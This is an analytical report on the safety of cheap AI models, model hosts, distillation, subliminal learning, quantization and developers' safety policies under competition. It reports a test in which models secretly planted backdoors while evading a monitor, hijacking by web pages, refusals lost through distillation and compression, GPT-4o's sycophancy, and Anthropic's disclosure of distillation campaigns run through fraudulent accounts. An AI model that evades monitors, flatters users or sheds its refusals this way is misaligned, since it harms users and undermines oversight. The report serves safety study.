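OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in 2026 as three models: Sol, the flagship; Terra, a cheaper option; and Luna, the cheapest and fastest. In the system card, OpenAI treats all three as having "High" capability in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, and adapts the safeguards to each model.

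This classification describes how much harm a model could help someone do. It does not rank the three models by behavior, so it is not OpenAI's equivalent of Anthropic's audit. But it shows that customers can no longer assume a leading developer's cheapest model is too weak to be dangerous.

OpenAI's testing policy gives some protection to people who use cheap settings. For an August update, OpenAI ran its capability tests at the highest level of reasoning and its safety tests at the lowest, because the lowest level covers most use. OpenAI had earlier found that reasoning models followed its safety guidelines more consistently, so safety tests are probably also harder to pass at the lowest level.

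As with Claude, a newer OpenAI model did better. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra set off roughly half as many warnings for serious misaligned behavior as GPT-5.6 Sol. Both were flagship models, so the comparison is between generations, not prices.

OpenAI also began monitoring all of Astra's external work with tools, at what it called "significant compute cost". Such costs could make a cheap product harder to protect. If monitoring cost 50 cents per million tokens, it would add 12.5% to the price of a model sold at $4 per million tokens and 250% to the price of one sold at 20 cents. A developer could use a cheaper monitor for the cheaper model or check only a sample of its work, but either might miss more problems.

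### How a weaker model can be both safer and less safe

Weaker models are safer when the danger comes from what a model can do. They know less about weapons, find fewer software flaws and are worse at deceiving the people who check their work. Anthropic gave its models ordinary work and tested whether they could also do something harmful, such as leaving a secret entrance for hackers, without an automated monitor noticing. When the monitor could not read the model's reasoning, Haiku 5.5 succeeded 6% of the time and Opus 5.5 49%. Haiku 5.5's rate was lower partly because it often declined to try and partly because it was not skilled enough to hide most of its attempts.

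The same model is less safe when the danger comes from its mistakes. An agent that reads a web page must distinguish its user's instructions from the text of the page. A less capable model may confuse the two more easily, which would help explain why Haiku 5.5 was hijacked more often than Opus 5.5. If 1,000 companies used Haiku 5.5 and each faced a determined attacker like the one in that test, about 71 would be successfully attacked, compared with about 10 if they used Opus 5.5.

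A buyer who moves from Opus 5.5 to Haiku 5.5 therefore reduces one risk and increases another. Neither risk is large if the model only summarizes public documents and has no access to anything valuable. Hijacking is the more important risk for an assistant that reads strangers' emails and can send replies, while both risks matter for an agent that maintains a bank's software.

Cheaper models are also losing the safety advantage of being less capable. Anthropic released Haiku 4.5 in October 2025 with lighter safeguards than Sonnet 4.5 because tests showed it was well below the company's threshold for dangerous capabilities. A year later, Anthropic treated Haiku 5.5 as able to significantly help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, and released it with filters like those on Opus 5. Buyers of cheap models keep moving to more capable ones at similar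 prices, so the models they use will also reach such thresholds, some time after frontier models do. The public's protection will then depend on whether developers add safeguards as their models become more capable. Anthropic and OpenAI added them to their small models, but the downloaded versions of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 have no external filter.

### The same model from different hosts

Testing a model once does not show how every copy of it behaves. In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) studied open-weight models as customers buy them, from competing inference providers. They used records from October to December 2025 from AI Ping, a service that sends requests to many providers. Several of the researchers work for the team behind AI Ping, which has an interest in showing that choosing between providers is worthwhile.

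Researchers found that most hosts priced popular models within 5% of the developer's price, but the service varied much more. Some hosts responded slowly to fewer than 0.3% of requests, and others to nearly 5%. Hosts also accepted different amounts of text, so a long contract that fits at one host might be too long for another running the same model. Choosing among hosts reduced the cost of about 1.5 million requests to Qwen3-32B by 37.8%, compared with the developer's official price. For DeepSeek-V3.2, it raised the average speed by about 90%.

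These findings are about service quality. The researchers did not test whether hosts refused the same harmful requests, resisted the same hijacking attacks, or gave equally good answers. The 37.8% saving therefore does not show whether customers gave up any safety.

The study still has some bearing on safety. Hosts may compress a model, retrain it, add their own filters or change its instructions, all under the original name. A result that CAISI got for GLM-5.2 on its own servers may therefore not hold at the cheapest host. Some hosts also misreported failures, for example by marking an empty reply as a success. An agent that took such a reply to mean "no problems found" could wrongly approve a payment or delete a file.

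Older models also stayed in use after their successors arrived. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, still had substantial traffic despite later Qwen releases. The researchers suggest that companies may keep a version once they have tested it and built their prompts around it. If that is the reason, those companies will be slow to adopt a safer new version, even when it costs no more.

Comparing safety across hosts would be fairly simple. A tester could send the same harmful and harmless requests to every host of one model, with the same settings, and count the refusals. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) made a partial comparison, testing Kimi K3 on Moonshot's own service with a filter and at another host without one. But the model reasoned before answering only on Moonshot's service, so a difference in the results could come from the filter, the reasoning or both.

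## What distillation and compression pass on

A developer can make a cheap model more capable by training it on the outputs of an expensive one. This is called distillation, and the two models are called the student and the teacher. The student acquires some of the teacher's skills for much less than they cost to develop, but it may also acquire some of the teacher's dispositions, good or bad. Companies also make models cheaper to run by compressing them or retraining them for a single task, and both can change how a model responds to a harmful request.

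### How DeepSeek distilled R1

DeepSeek gave an unusually full account of the method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). In January 2025 it released its reasoning model R1 along with six smaller models, which it had made like this:

1. An intermediate version of R1 wrote several step-by-step solutions to each of a large set of problems, mostly in mathematics and programming.
2. DeepSeek kept only the correct solutions and threw out those that mixed languages or were hard to read. About 600,000 remained.
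3. It added about 200,000 examples of other work, such as writing, translation and factual questions, partly from the training data of its earlier model, V3.
4. It trained four of Alibaba's Qwen models and two of Meta's Llama models to reproduce these examples, going through the whole set two or three times.

DeepSeek trained the students without reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and gets a reward for correct answers. For comparison, it trained one Qwen model with reinforcement learning. The table shows the percentage of questions each model got right on a high school mathematics competition, a set of graduate-level science questions and a programming test.

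| Model | Mathematics | Science | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Qwen 32B, distilled | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Qwen 32B, reinforcement learning | 47.0 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| Qwen 7B, distilled | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| GPT-4o | 9.3 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

The two 32B models started from the same parameters, so the gap between them comes from the training. The distilled model, trained on 800,000 finished answers, did far better than the one trained by trial and error, which generated more than five million answers over 10,000 rounds. Even the distilled 7B model, with less than a quarter of the parameters, beat the trial-and-error model in mathematics.

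#### Who pays for what

The teacher's owner pays for the training that first produces the skill. DeepSeek estimated that training R1 cost $294,000, assuming each chip rents for $2 an hour. Most of that, $202,000, went to R1-Zero, an earlier version that learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone. The total excludes the cost of training R1's base model, which had already learned from 14.8 trillion tokens of text.

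The student model's owner pays for the teacher's answers and a short training run. DeepSeek's 800,000 training examples come to about 4.3 billion tokens. At Claude Opus 5.5's list price of $20 per million output tokens, that much text would cost about $86,000, or half that with the batch discount. A buyer who discarded some answers, as DeepSeek did, would pay more.

Training a 32B student on the examples three times would then cost roughly $3,500. This estimate assumes six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, a common rule of thumb, and a $2-an-hour chip that performs 400 trillion operations a second.

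These figures understate the cost of copying, because the student's owner also needs a base model. DeepSeek used base models that Alibaba and Meta had trained and given away. Distilled students also tend to perform worse than their teachers, as DeepSeek's did. DeepSeek's researchers concluded that going beyond existing models may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

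### The dispute over unauthorized copying

DeepSeek released R1 under a license that lets anyone reuse it. Anthropic's terms of service do not allow competitors to train on Claude's answers, and in February 2026 it accused three Chinese developers of doing so on a huge scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives these figures:

| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | What it was after |
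|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, politically safe replies |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Agents, coding, data analysis, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, use of tools |

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China. It said the developers got around this with about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Anthropic identified the developers through internet addresses, request records and, in some cases, other companies that had seen the same activity. It described this evidence but did not publish the records.

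Anthropic acknowledged that frontier developers routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions. In Fortune, Lichtenberg (2026) described the accusation as part of a long debate over what separates fraud from standard industry practice.

The number of exchanges is a poor measure of what a developer gained. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges are less than a fifth of the number of examples it used to train its own student models, but Anthropic says it had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria. Grades can guide a model's reinforcement learning without giving it any text to imitate.

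#### The accusations in September

The US government made similar accusations on September 8. A joint advisory from the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), named Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai as well as the three developers Anthropic had accused. It listed versions of Claude, OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok among the models the companies had copied. The agencies called distillation the core of these companies' strategy and said that DeepSeek had used it to train V3 and R1. They also said the companies cut costs by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among developers to exploit the flat monthly fee.

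Anthropic reported more campaigns that month, by seven Chinese developers. It attributed one operation, of 151 million exchanges, to Alibaba, according to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026). That is about nine times the February total for all three developers. Some developers also bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, thought such purchases would be harder to stop than direct querying. He also reported that China had threatened countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain Chinese AI models.

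DeepSeek's own paper, written before these accusations, addresses part of them. DeepSeek says it trained V3's base model only on ordinary web pages and e-books. Some of those pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models, but DeepSeek says it did not deliberately add such text in the last phase of that training. Reinforcement learning raised R1-Zero's score in the mathematics competition from 15.6% to 77.9%, without worked solutions to copy. The same method also improved a Qwen model released before OpenAI's first reasoning model, so that gain could not have come from OpenAI's reasoning text.

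This is good evidence that reinforcement learning works without a teacher model. But DeepSeek could still have used another company's outputs at other stages, so this evidence cannot settle the agencies' claim about V3 and R1.

How much the copying saved is also uncertain. Anthropic wrote that it takes "a fraction of the time" and cost of independent development, and the NSA, CISA and FBI described shorter timelines and lower spending, but these descriptions are not estimates. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* notes that the disclosures do not measure how much China's AI industry depends on distillation.

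### Do safeguards get left behind?

Anthropic argued that models built through illicit distillation are "unlikely to retain" the original model's safeguards, but it did not report testing such a model. Whether the argument is right depends on where a safeguard is implemented.

Distillation cannot pass on a filter that runs outside the model, because the student does not imitate the filter. DeepSeek's own R1 service, for example, uses a second model to review risky conversations. In DeepSeek's jailbreak tests, 85.9% of R1's replies were unsafe without this system and 4.3% were unsafe with it. A company that distilled or downloaded R1 would not have this protection unless it added its own filter.

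A student can learn refusals that come from the original model itself, but only if whoever copies the model collects them. DeepSeek's examples probably contained few refusals by R1, because the 600,000 reasoning examples came from a version that had not yet been trained to avoid harmful replies. That training came in a late stage and used 106,000 responses that DeepSeek had labeled safe or unsafe. Five of the six students also started as base models, which have had no training in how to refuse.

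Choosing examples for their correct answers could also affect the student model's honesty. A developer that keeps only correct solutions discards teacher outputs such as "I can't solve this problem." The student then trains on hundreds of thousands of problems that all end in a confident answer. This could make it overconfident even if the developer didn't intend that, although DeepSeek did not test for the effect.

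#### When a student already refuses

A student model that starts with safety training can lose some of it during distillation, even when every example is harmless. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured both usefulness and safety in several families of models. Distillation on ordinary instructions made the students better at their tasks but more likely to comply with harmful requests. The format of the examples made the loss of safety worse. The researchers trained only a small set of added parameters and did not cover specialized work such as coding, so the size of the loss may differ in commercial training.

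Including refusals in the examples does not reliably fix this. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, a 2026 study, reports that distillation meant to help three small models resist jailbreaks in many languages made them easier to jailbreak. When the researchers used only simple refusals, attacks succeeded less often than before any distillation on Llama (by 6.7 percentage points) and Qwen (by 1.7 points), but still succeeded 7 points more often on Gemma. All three models became worse at school mathematics with either set of examples. The researchers concluded that better examples could solve the safety problem but not the loss of reasoning.

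Other experiments had more success. In *ThinkSafe* (2026), a distilled version of R1 became 25.3% safer after training on examples from a Qwen model, though it got worse at reasoning. In *SafeSteer* (2026), the teacher refused nearly everything, including harmless requests, but its student became safer without becoming as unhelpful. Developers can therefore design training so that a student learns only part of its teacher's caution.

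What the student learns may still be shallow. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) found that whether the 8B Llama model DeepSeek distilled from R1 refused a harmful request depended heavily on the first sentence of its reasoning. In OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, the decision developed more gradually. The researchers suggest one possible cause is that a distilled model copies the appearance of careful deliberation without all of its function, but the two models also differ in many other ways.

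The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than Anthropic's. Copying a model never transfers its external filters, and it loses refusals when the copier does not request them from the original model or does not preserve those the student model already has. A copier who wants to keep refusals can do so, but this takes some effort and may reduce the student's reasoning ability.

### Traits that pass through unrelated text

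In all of these cases, somebody reading the examples could at least look for the behavior in question. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a trait can also pass through text that has nothing to do with it. They called this subliminal learning. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment:

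1. They instructed a teacher model to love a particular animal, actor or politician.
2. The teacher continued 30,000 random sequences of numbers.
3. They removed every output that was not in the right format and kept 10,000.
4. They trained a fresh copy of the same model on those numbers. As a control, they trained another copy on numbers from a teacher without the instruction.
5. They asked both students to name a favorite.

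In one of the largest effects, a Qwen student whose teacher had been told to love Donald Trump named him in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the control. A simple classifier trained to tell a trait-carrying teacher's numbers from ordinary ones did barely better than chance.

But the effect was not universal. Student models whose teachers favored elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals less often than the control did. Google's Gemma showed smaller effects than Qwen, and a Mistral model showed almost none. Sequences of chess moves also transmitted the traits, though more weakly than numbers did.

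Skills can pass in the same way. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher model that counted letters with 95.2% accuracy answered unrelated instructions. Training a student on those answers raised its letter-counting accuracy from 27.3% to 59.8%, closing almost half of the gap to the teacher. The student already had the skill in a weaker form, so this does not show that unrelated text can teach a new one.

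#### A teacher that stops refusing

In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) report the version of the experiment most relevant to safety. They weakened two teachers' refusals by different amounts, then trained students only on the teachers' answers to harmless requests. The table shows how many of 100 harmful requests each model complied with.

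| Teacher's refusals | Llama-2 teacher | Llama-2 student | Qwen2.5 teacher | Qwen2.5 student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Slightly weakened | 14 | 1 | 23 | 12 |
| Moderately weakened | 45 | 5 | 59 | 25 |
| Strongly weakened | 94 | 25 | 83 | 41 |
| Most weakened | 97 | 33 | 92 | 60 |

At the strongest setting, the Qwen teacher complied with 88 more requests than in the first row, and its student complied with 54 more. The student therefore inherited about 61% of its teacher's loss of safety (54 ÷ 88). The Llama student showed little loss of safety until its teacher complied with nearly every request, and then it inherited between a quarter and a third of the loss.

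A company that checked these training examples for harmful content would have found none. It would have had to test the student.

#### Why the teacher and student need a shared origin

A simplified example shows how training on a model's numbers can pass on its fondness for owls. Suppose a model's fondness for owls depends on one parameter, p, and the numbers it writes depend on the sum of p and a second parameter, q. Training the teacher to be fonder of owls raises p by 0.1, which also shifts its numbers by 0.1. A student that starts from the same parameters has to raise p + q by 0.1 to match those numbers. Ordinary training splits the change evenly, so p rises by 0.05 and the student acquires half of the teacher's extra fondness.

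If a student from another family produces numbers that depend on q − p, training lowers its p by 0.05 to match the same shift in the numbers, and its preference for owls weakens.

The general argument covers one small training step. Let g be the direction in which the teacher's error on the trait increases fastest, so that learning the trait moves the teacher by −εg. Let J be the matrix that describes how the model's outputs on the unrelated text respond to its parameters. A student that starts from the same point and minimizes its squared difference from the teacher moves by −ηεJᵀJg, where ε and η are small step sizes. Its own error on the trait then changes by

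−ηε‖Jg‖²,

which is never positive. Imitating the teacher on any text at all can only move the student toward the trait or leave it where it was.

This argument does not cover real training, which takes thousands of steps. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) found that the two directions stayed aligned over many steps, but in a small network that recognizes handwritten digits.

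The need for a shared origin greatly limits how far subliminal learning can spread dispositions through the market. A large teacher and a small student cannot have the same parameters, and R1's students came from other companies. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) reports that the effect does not appear when the teacher and student come from different base models. In at least one reported exception, a trait passed between different kinds of model through ordinary language rather than numbers. Most follow-up work has not looked for others. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), for example, used only open models with identical starting points and left closed frontier models for later research.

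Subliminal learning is a more realistic worry when companies customize the same open-weight model. One firm might retrain Qwen in a way that weakens its refusals, then publish a set of harmless customer service replies written by its version. If a second firm trains its own copy of the same Qwen model on those replies, that copy could pick up the weakness.

#### How fragile is the effect?

Even when models share an origin, subliminal learning may depend on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap training method that leaves a model's original parameters unchanged and trains a small addition to them. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 parameters, an addition of rank 16 has only 131,072 trainable numbers, or 0.8% as many as the original. A higher rank means more trainable numbers.

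Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect was strongest at intermediate LoRA ranks and disappeared when they trained all the parameters. A Qwen model that named wolves in 8.9% of answers before training did so in 20.8% at rank 8, 50.4% at rank 32 and 22.0% at rank 256. At rank 32, removing the standing instructions that had accompanied the training examples reduced the figure to 12.9%.

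If this holds generally, developers that can afford to train every parameter face less risk than small firms that customize models cheaply. But Cloud and colleagues also found the effect when they used OpenAI's training service, and OpenAI does not disclose which method that service used. Researchers disagree about the mechanism. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) argues that the student learns the equivalent of a steering vector, a single direction added to the model's internal activity. A low-rank addition would be well suited to storing such a vector.

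A trait can also fade as it passes down a chain of models. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to mention owls when asked to choose an animal. They trained a fresh copy of the original model on numbers the teacher generated, trained another fresh copy on numbers from the first, and continued for ten generations. The first student mentioned owls in 55.6% of its answers and the tenth in 21.1%, so after the first student the rate fell by only about a tenth of its value per generation. They ran three such chains and chose two of the teachers partly because their outputs were easy to use, so other teachers might pass on less.

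The tenth student never mentioned owls when the researchers removed its standing instructions, but measurements of its internal activity still showed a trace of the trait on every question. An ordinary safety test could miss a trait in the same way if its instructions differed from the finished product's.

### Compression and harmless retraining

Quantization makes a model cheaper to run by storing each parameter with fewer bits. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter and 35 gigabytes at 4 bits, so the 4-bit version can run on much cheaper hardware. This gives hosts of open-weight models a reason to quantize them.

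*Silent Alarm* (2026) describes earlier findings that compression weakened a model's refusals in some cases and strengthened them in others. Moderate compression to 4 bits sometimes preserved or improved trustworthiness. A likely reason for the mixed results is that rounding millions of parameters slightly disturbs every decision the model makes. Its response to a borderline request may therefore change from a refusal to an answer, or the reverse.

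The method of compression matters too. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) reviews studies of two main approaches: retraining a model to cope with lower precision, and compressing a finished model without retraining. The first tends to weaken safety, while results for the second are inconclusive. One of the studies found that larger models behaved more consistently across methods than smaller ones. This matters to buyers of cheap models, which are often both small and compressed. Most of the studies tested only in English.

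Buyers generally check whether a compressed model still does their work. This does not tell them whether it is still safe, a point made in the title of *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (2026). Suppose a compressed model answers 94% of a company's questions correctly, down from 95%, but complies with 15% of harmful requests instead of 5%. The company would see only the one-point drop in accuracy and keep using the cheaper model.

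Retraining a model for a harmless task carries a similar risk. The review of compression studies cites research in which fine-tuning without harmful examples weakened safety mechanisms, and the experiments on distilling harmless instructions support the same conclusion. Companies such as Pinterest and Airbnb customize open-weight models on their own data, so they cannot assume that the developer's safety results still apply. They would need to repeat the safety tests after each round of training.

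Nearly all of this research measures refusals or resistance to jailbreaks, not honesty. After compression or retraining, a model that still refuses to explain how to make a weapon might be more likely to claim that it finished a task when it did not.

### How copying changes the reward for safety

When competitors can copy a model through distillation, its developer has less time to earn back what it spent on making the model better behaved. Suppose a developer spends $60 million on reliability and earns an extra $10 million a month until a competitor's model is as reliable. If the competitor takes nine months to catch up, the developer makes a $30 million profit. If distillation lets the competitor catch up in three, the developer loses $30 million and has less reason to invest in reliability again.

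The best open-weight model was about three months behind the closed frontier in December 2026. Distillation may be part of the reason the lag was so short, but the published accusations do not show how much it contributed. MiniMax switched to a new Claude model within a day, which suggests that copiers at least start quickly.

Misuse safeguards are a different case, because most customers pay little or nothing extra for them. A competitor that copies Claude's coding ability but not its filters loses few sales, and it avoids the cost of running the filters and the complaints about mistaken refusals. Copying therefore puts the developer that pays for such safeguards at a disadvantage as soon as the copy goes on sale, no matter how long that developer had the market to itself.

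Copying can also spread good behavior. Millions of coding exchanges with Claude would include many in which it reports a failed test or asks before deleting a file. A student model trained on them could learn these habits along with the programming, since both are in the same text and buyers want both. Refusals are less likely to spread this way, because a copier interested in coding has no reason to collect them. Nobody has yet shown that good habits spread to the models in the dispute. A copier can also use a careful teacher model for purposes its developer would not choose. Anthropic says that DeepSeek also used Claude to write politically safe replies, probably to steer its own models away from censored topics.

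Safe dispositions are most likely to spread when a developer distills its own flagship into a cheaper model. The developer chooses the training examples, can include refusals, and can put the same filters around both models. OpenAI did something similar when it trained its fast default model to handle conversations with distressed users as well as its slower reasoning model did.

Anthropic is developing ways to make Claude's answers less useful for unauthorized training without making them worse for customers. It has also tightened identity checks on accounts for education, security research and startups, the routes that copiers used most. If these measures work, Anthropic will have more time to recover what it spends on safety. Competitors' cheap models will also learn less from Claude, including any cautious behavior they would have learned along with its skills.

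## How developers have acted under competition

Anthropic's identity checks protect its revenue as well as its safeguards, so the decision to tighten them was fairly easy. Developers face a harder choice when safety slows them down or loses them customers. OpenAI and Anthropic have made several such choices since April 2025. Both published their reasons, but a company is unlikely to admit that it weakened a safeguard to win business, so its actions are often better evidence than its explanations.

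### OpenAI's exception for careless rivals

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers models that could cause severe harm, which it defines as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people or doing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model has "High" capability if, for example, it could meaningfully help a novice make a known biological weapon. OpenAI promises not to release such a model until its safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk.

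On April 15, 2025, OpenAI announced an exception in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). It may adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) attaches four conditions:

1. OpenAI must rigorously confirm that this has happened.
2. It must judge that loosening its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
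3. It must publicly acknowledge the change.
4. It must keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and share information to support that claim.

The argument for the exception is that strict safeguards achieve less when attackers can use another developer's model. Suppose attackers can complete 20% of their tasks with a rival's unprotected model, but only 3% with OpenAI's. If OpenAI loosened its safeguards and attackers could complete 15% with its model, they would still do better with the rival's, so the overall risk might not change. The argument fails if attackers can combine the two models, or if the rival later adds safeguards and OpenAI's model becomes the easiest to misuse.

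OpenAI included the fourth condition to avoid "a race to the bottom on safety". If every developer followed the same rule, nobody could be the first to undercut the others. The exception matters only when some developer doesn't follow it, and that developer might compete on price. The downloaded versions of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, for example, have no external filter. As more open-weight models reach High capability, OpenAI may have more grounds for using the exception.

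Rivals' safeguards can also influence OpenAI's ordinary release decisions. When its safety advisers judge whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, they consider the baseline risk from other companies' models. OpenAI does not apply the four conditions to that judgment.

Fortune (2025) reported that the exception drew criticism. The Decoder noted that the new framework followed reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Shorter reviews suggest pressure to release models quickly, which is different from pressure to sell them cheaply. The exception permits weaker safeguards, but it is not evidence that OpenAI has weakened any. OpenAI (2026) said in May that the framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

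A footnote in OpenAI's framework says that a distilled or compressed version of a model normally needs no additional safety measures if OpenAI has found that the original falls short of High capability. This makes sense for dangerous capabilities, which compression rarely increases. But some of the compression experiments found a loss of refusals, which this rule would not catch.

### The GPT-4o update

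Ten days after publishing its framework, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The model validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The framework did not cover flattery, which falls far short of its definition of severe harm.

OpenAI trains its models by scoring their answers on several measures and making high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, it added a score based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It later concluded that this and other changes had weakened the influence of the main score, which had been limiting sycophancy.

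For example, suppose a balanced answer gets 0.8 on the main score and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering answer gets 0.6 and 0.9. Training on the main score alone favors the balanced answer, but training favors the flattering one if user ratings make up more than a third of the total score.

Before the release, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of people using the old one, and the results looked good. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy that could confirm this. OpenAI released the new version because users had responded well, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

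The update reached all users on Friday, April 25. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was behaving badly, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI did not mention rivals or costs in its account. The pressure came from its desire to please users, which matters commercially even when they pay nothing. The favorable test is weak evidence that people wanted more flattery, because it compared two whole versions of GPT-4o. The update also included changes to memory and fresher data, so people may have liked it for other reasons. That would fit the experiments in which extra flattery did not benefit a chatbot.

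The episode also shows that a developer can spread a disposition without any customer switching products. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. In the Price equation's terms, this was transmission, because users' ratings changed the model through training and the new behavior reached people who had never rated anything.

OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to block a release over behavior problems even when user tests look good. It corrected the sycophancy quickly because people could see the problem and because the model ran on OpenAI's own computers. The developer of an open-weight model could publish a corrected version but could not replace the copies people had already downloaded.

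### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, committed the company to pause development and release if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability (GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes the original terms). In earlier versions, Anthropic also warned that it might relax key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. It relaxed key commitments on February 24, 2026.

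Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons: tests often could not clearly show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and a single company might be unable to provide some of the protections planned for future models. For example, the research organization RAND has said that stopping the most capable state hackers from stealing a model is "currently not possible".

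One executive put more weight on rivals, telling TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) similarly argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this situation "has not yet arisen". It therefore gave up the promise because it expected such a loss, before competition had forced it to choose.

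The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. An appendix to the February version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* describes how rivals' behavior affects the company's promises about "highly capable" models, meaning those that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Will it delay? |
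|---|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor soon will | A strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk | Yes, while it believes it has a significant lead |
| Every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong safety argument | To match or exceed their overall reduction in risk | Yes, until it does |
| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | A significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

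The first two promises do not cover a close race in which one competitor is careless, and an open-weight developer could create that situation. The best open-weight model is only about three months behind, so Anthropic could struggle to show that no competitor would soon catch up. A single careless developer close behind would also release Anthropic from the second promise. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate, but it has not committed to doing so.

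Competition put pressure on Anthropic's expensive future commitments, but the company kept the protections it already had. It still promises that, whatever its rivals do, it will maintain filters and other controls for models that could help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. It introduced these protections in May 2025 and found that it could do so "at reasonable costs".

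Anthropic reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first version of its safety policy, and that some companies later added similar filters for biological weapons. This is some evidence that competitors copy safety practices as well as products, although these companies may have acted for their own reasons or because they expected new laws.

#### Who could stop a release?

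Anthropic may release a risky model on the grounds that rivals' models already pose much of the same danger. If that argument plays a major role, the chief executive, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must all approve the risk assessment.

That check could be weaker than it looks. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) examined the prospectus that Anthropic published in October before selling shares to the public. He found that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and he concluded that Anthropic will not slow frontier development on its own. In *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, Sharma (2026) urged investors to ask whether the authority to stop a release would remain if Anthropic missed a revenue target. Shareholders could add to the pressure to release quickly, but they could also want more caution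 if they expect an accident to destroy the company's value.

### When Anthropic accepted a delay

Anthropic has also delayed products and training for safety reasons. On April 7, 2026, it limited its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected partners in a program called Project Glasswing. The model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and Anthropic wanted to give the software industry time to prepare (Willison, *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*, 2026). The partners, which could test the model against their own products, included Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Cisco (Bloomberg, *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks*, 2026).

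In a statement quoted by WaveSpeedAI, Anthropic said it did not plan to make this version generally available but eventually wanted users to have safe access to models of the same class. About two months later, it released Claude Fable 5, which passed flagged requests to a weaker model, so the restriction mostly delayed sales.

The Mythos restriction was a real concession, since most customers had to wait for a better model. But it was easier to make because those customers could not buy the same hacking ability cheaply elsewhere. Even in July, Kimi K3 was far behind the leading American models at building attacks from known flaws. The restriction fits Armstrong and colleagues' race model, which predicts that a leader will be about as careful as its lead allows. If open-weight models are six to seven months behind in cybersecurity, a two-month delay uses up roughly a third of the lead over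 them.

Anthropic may also have had other motives. Serving a few partners takes less computing power than a general release, and the program gave large technology companies a reason to work closely with Anthropic.

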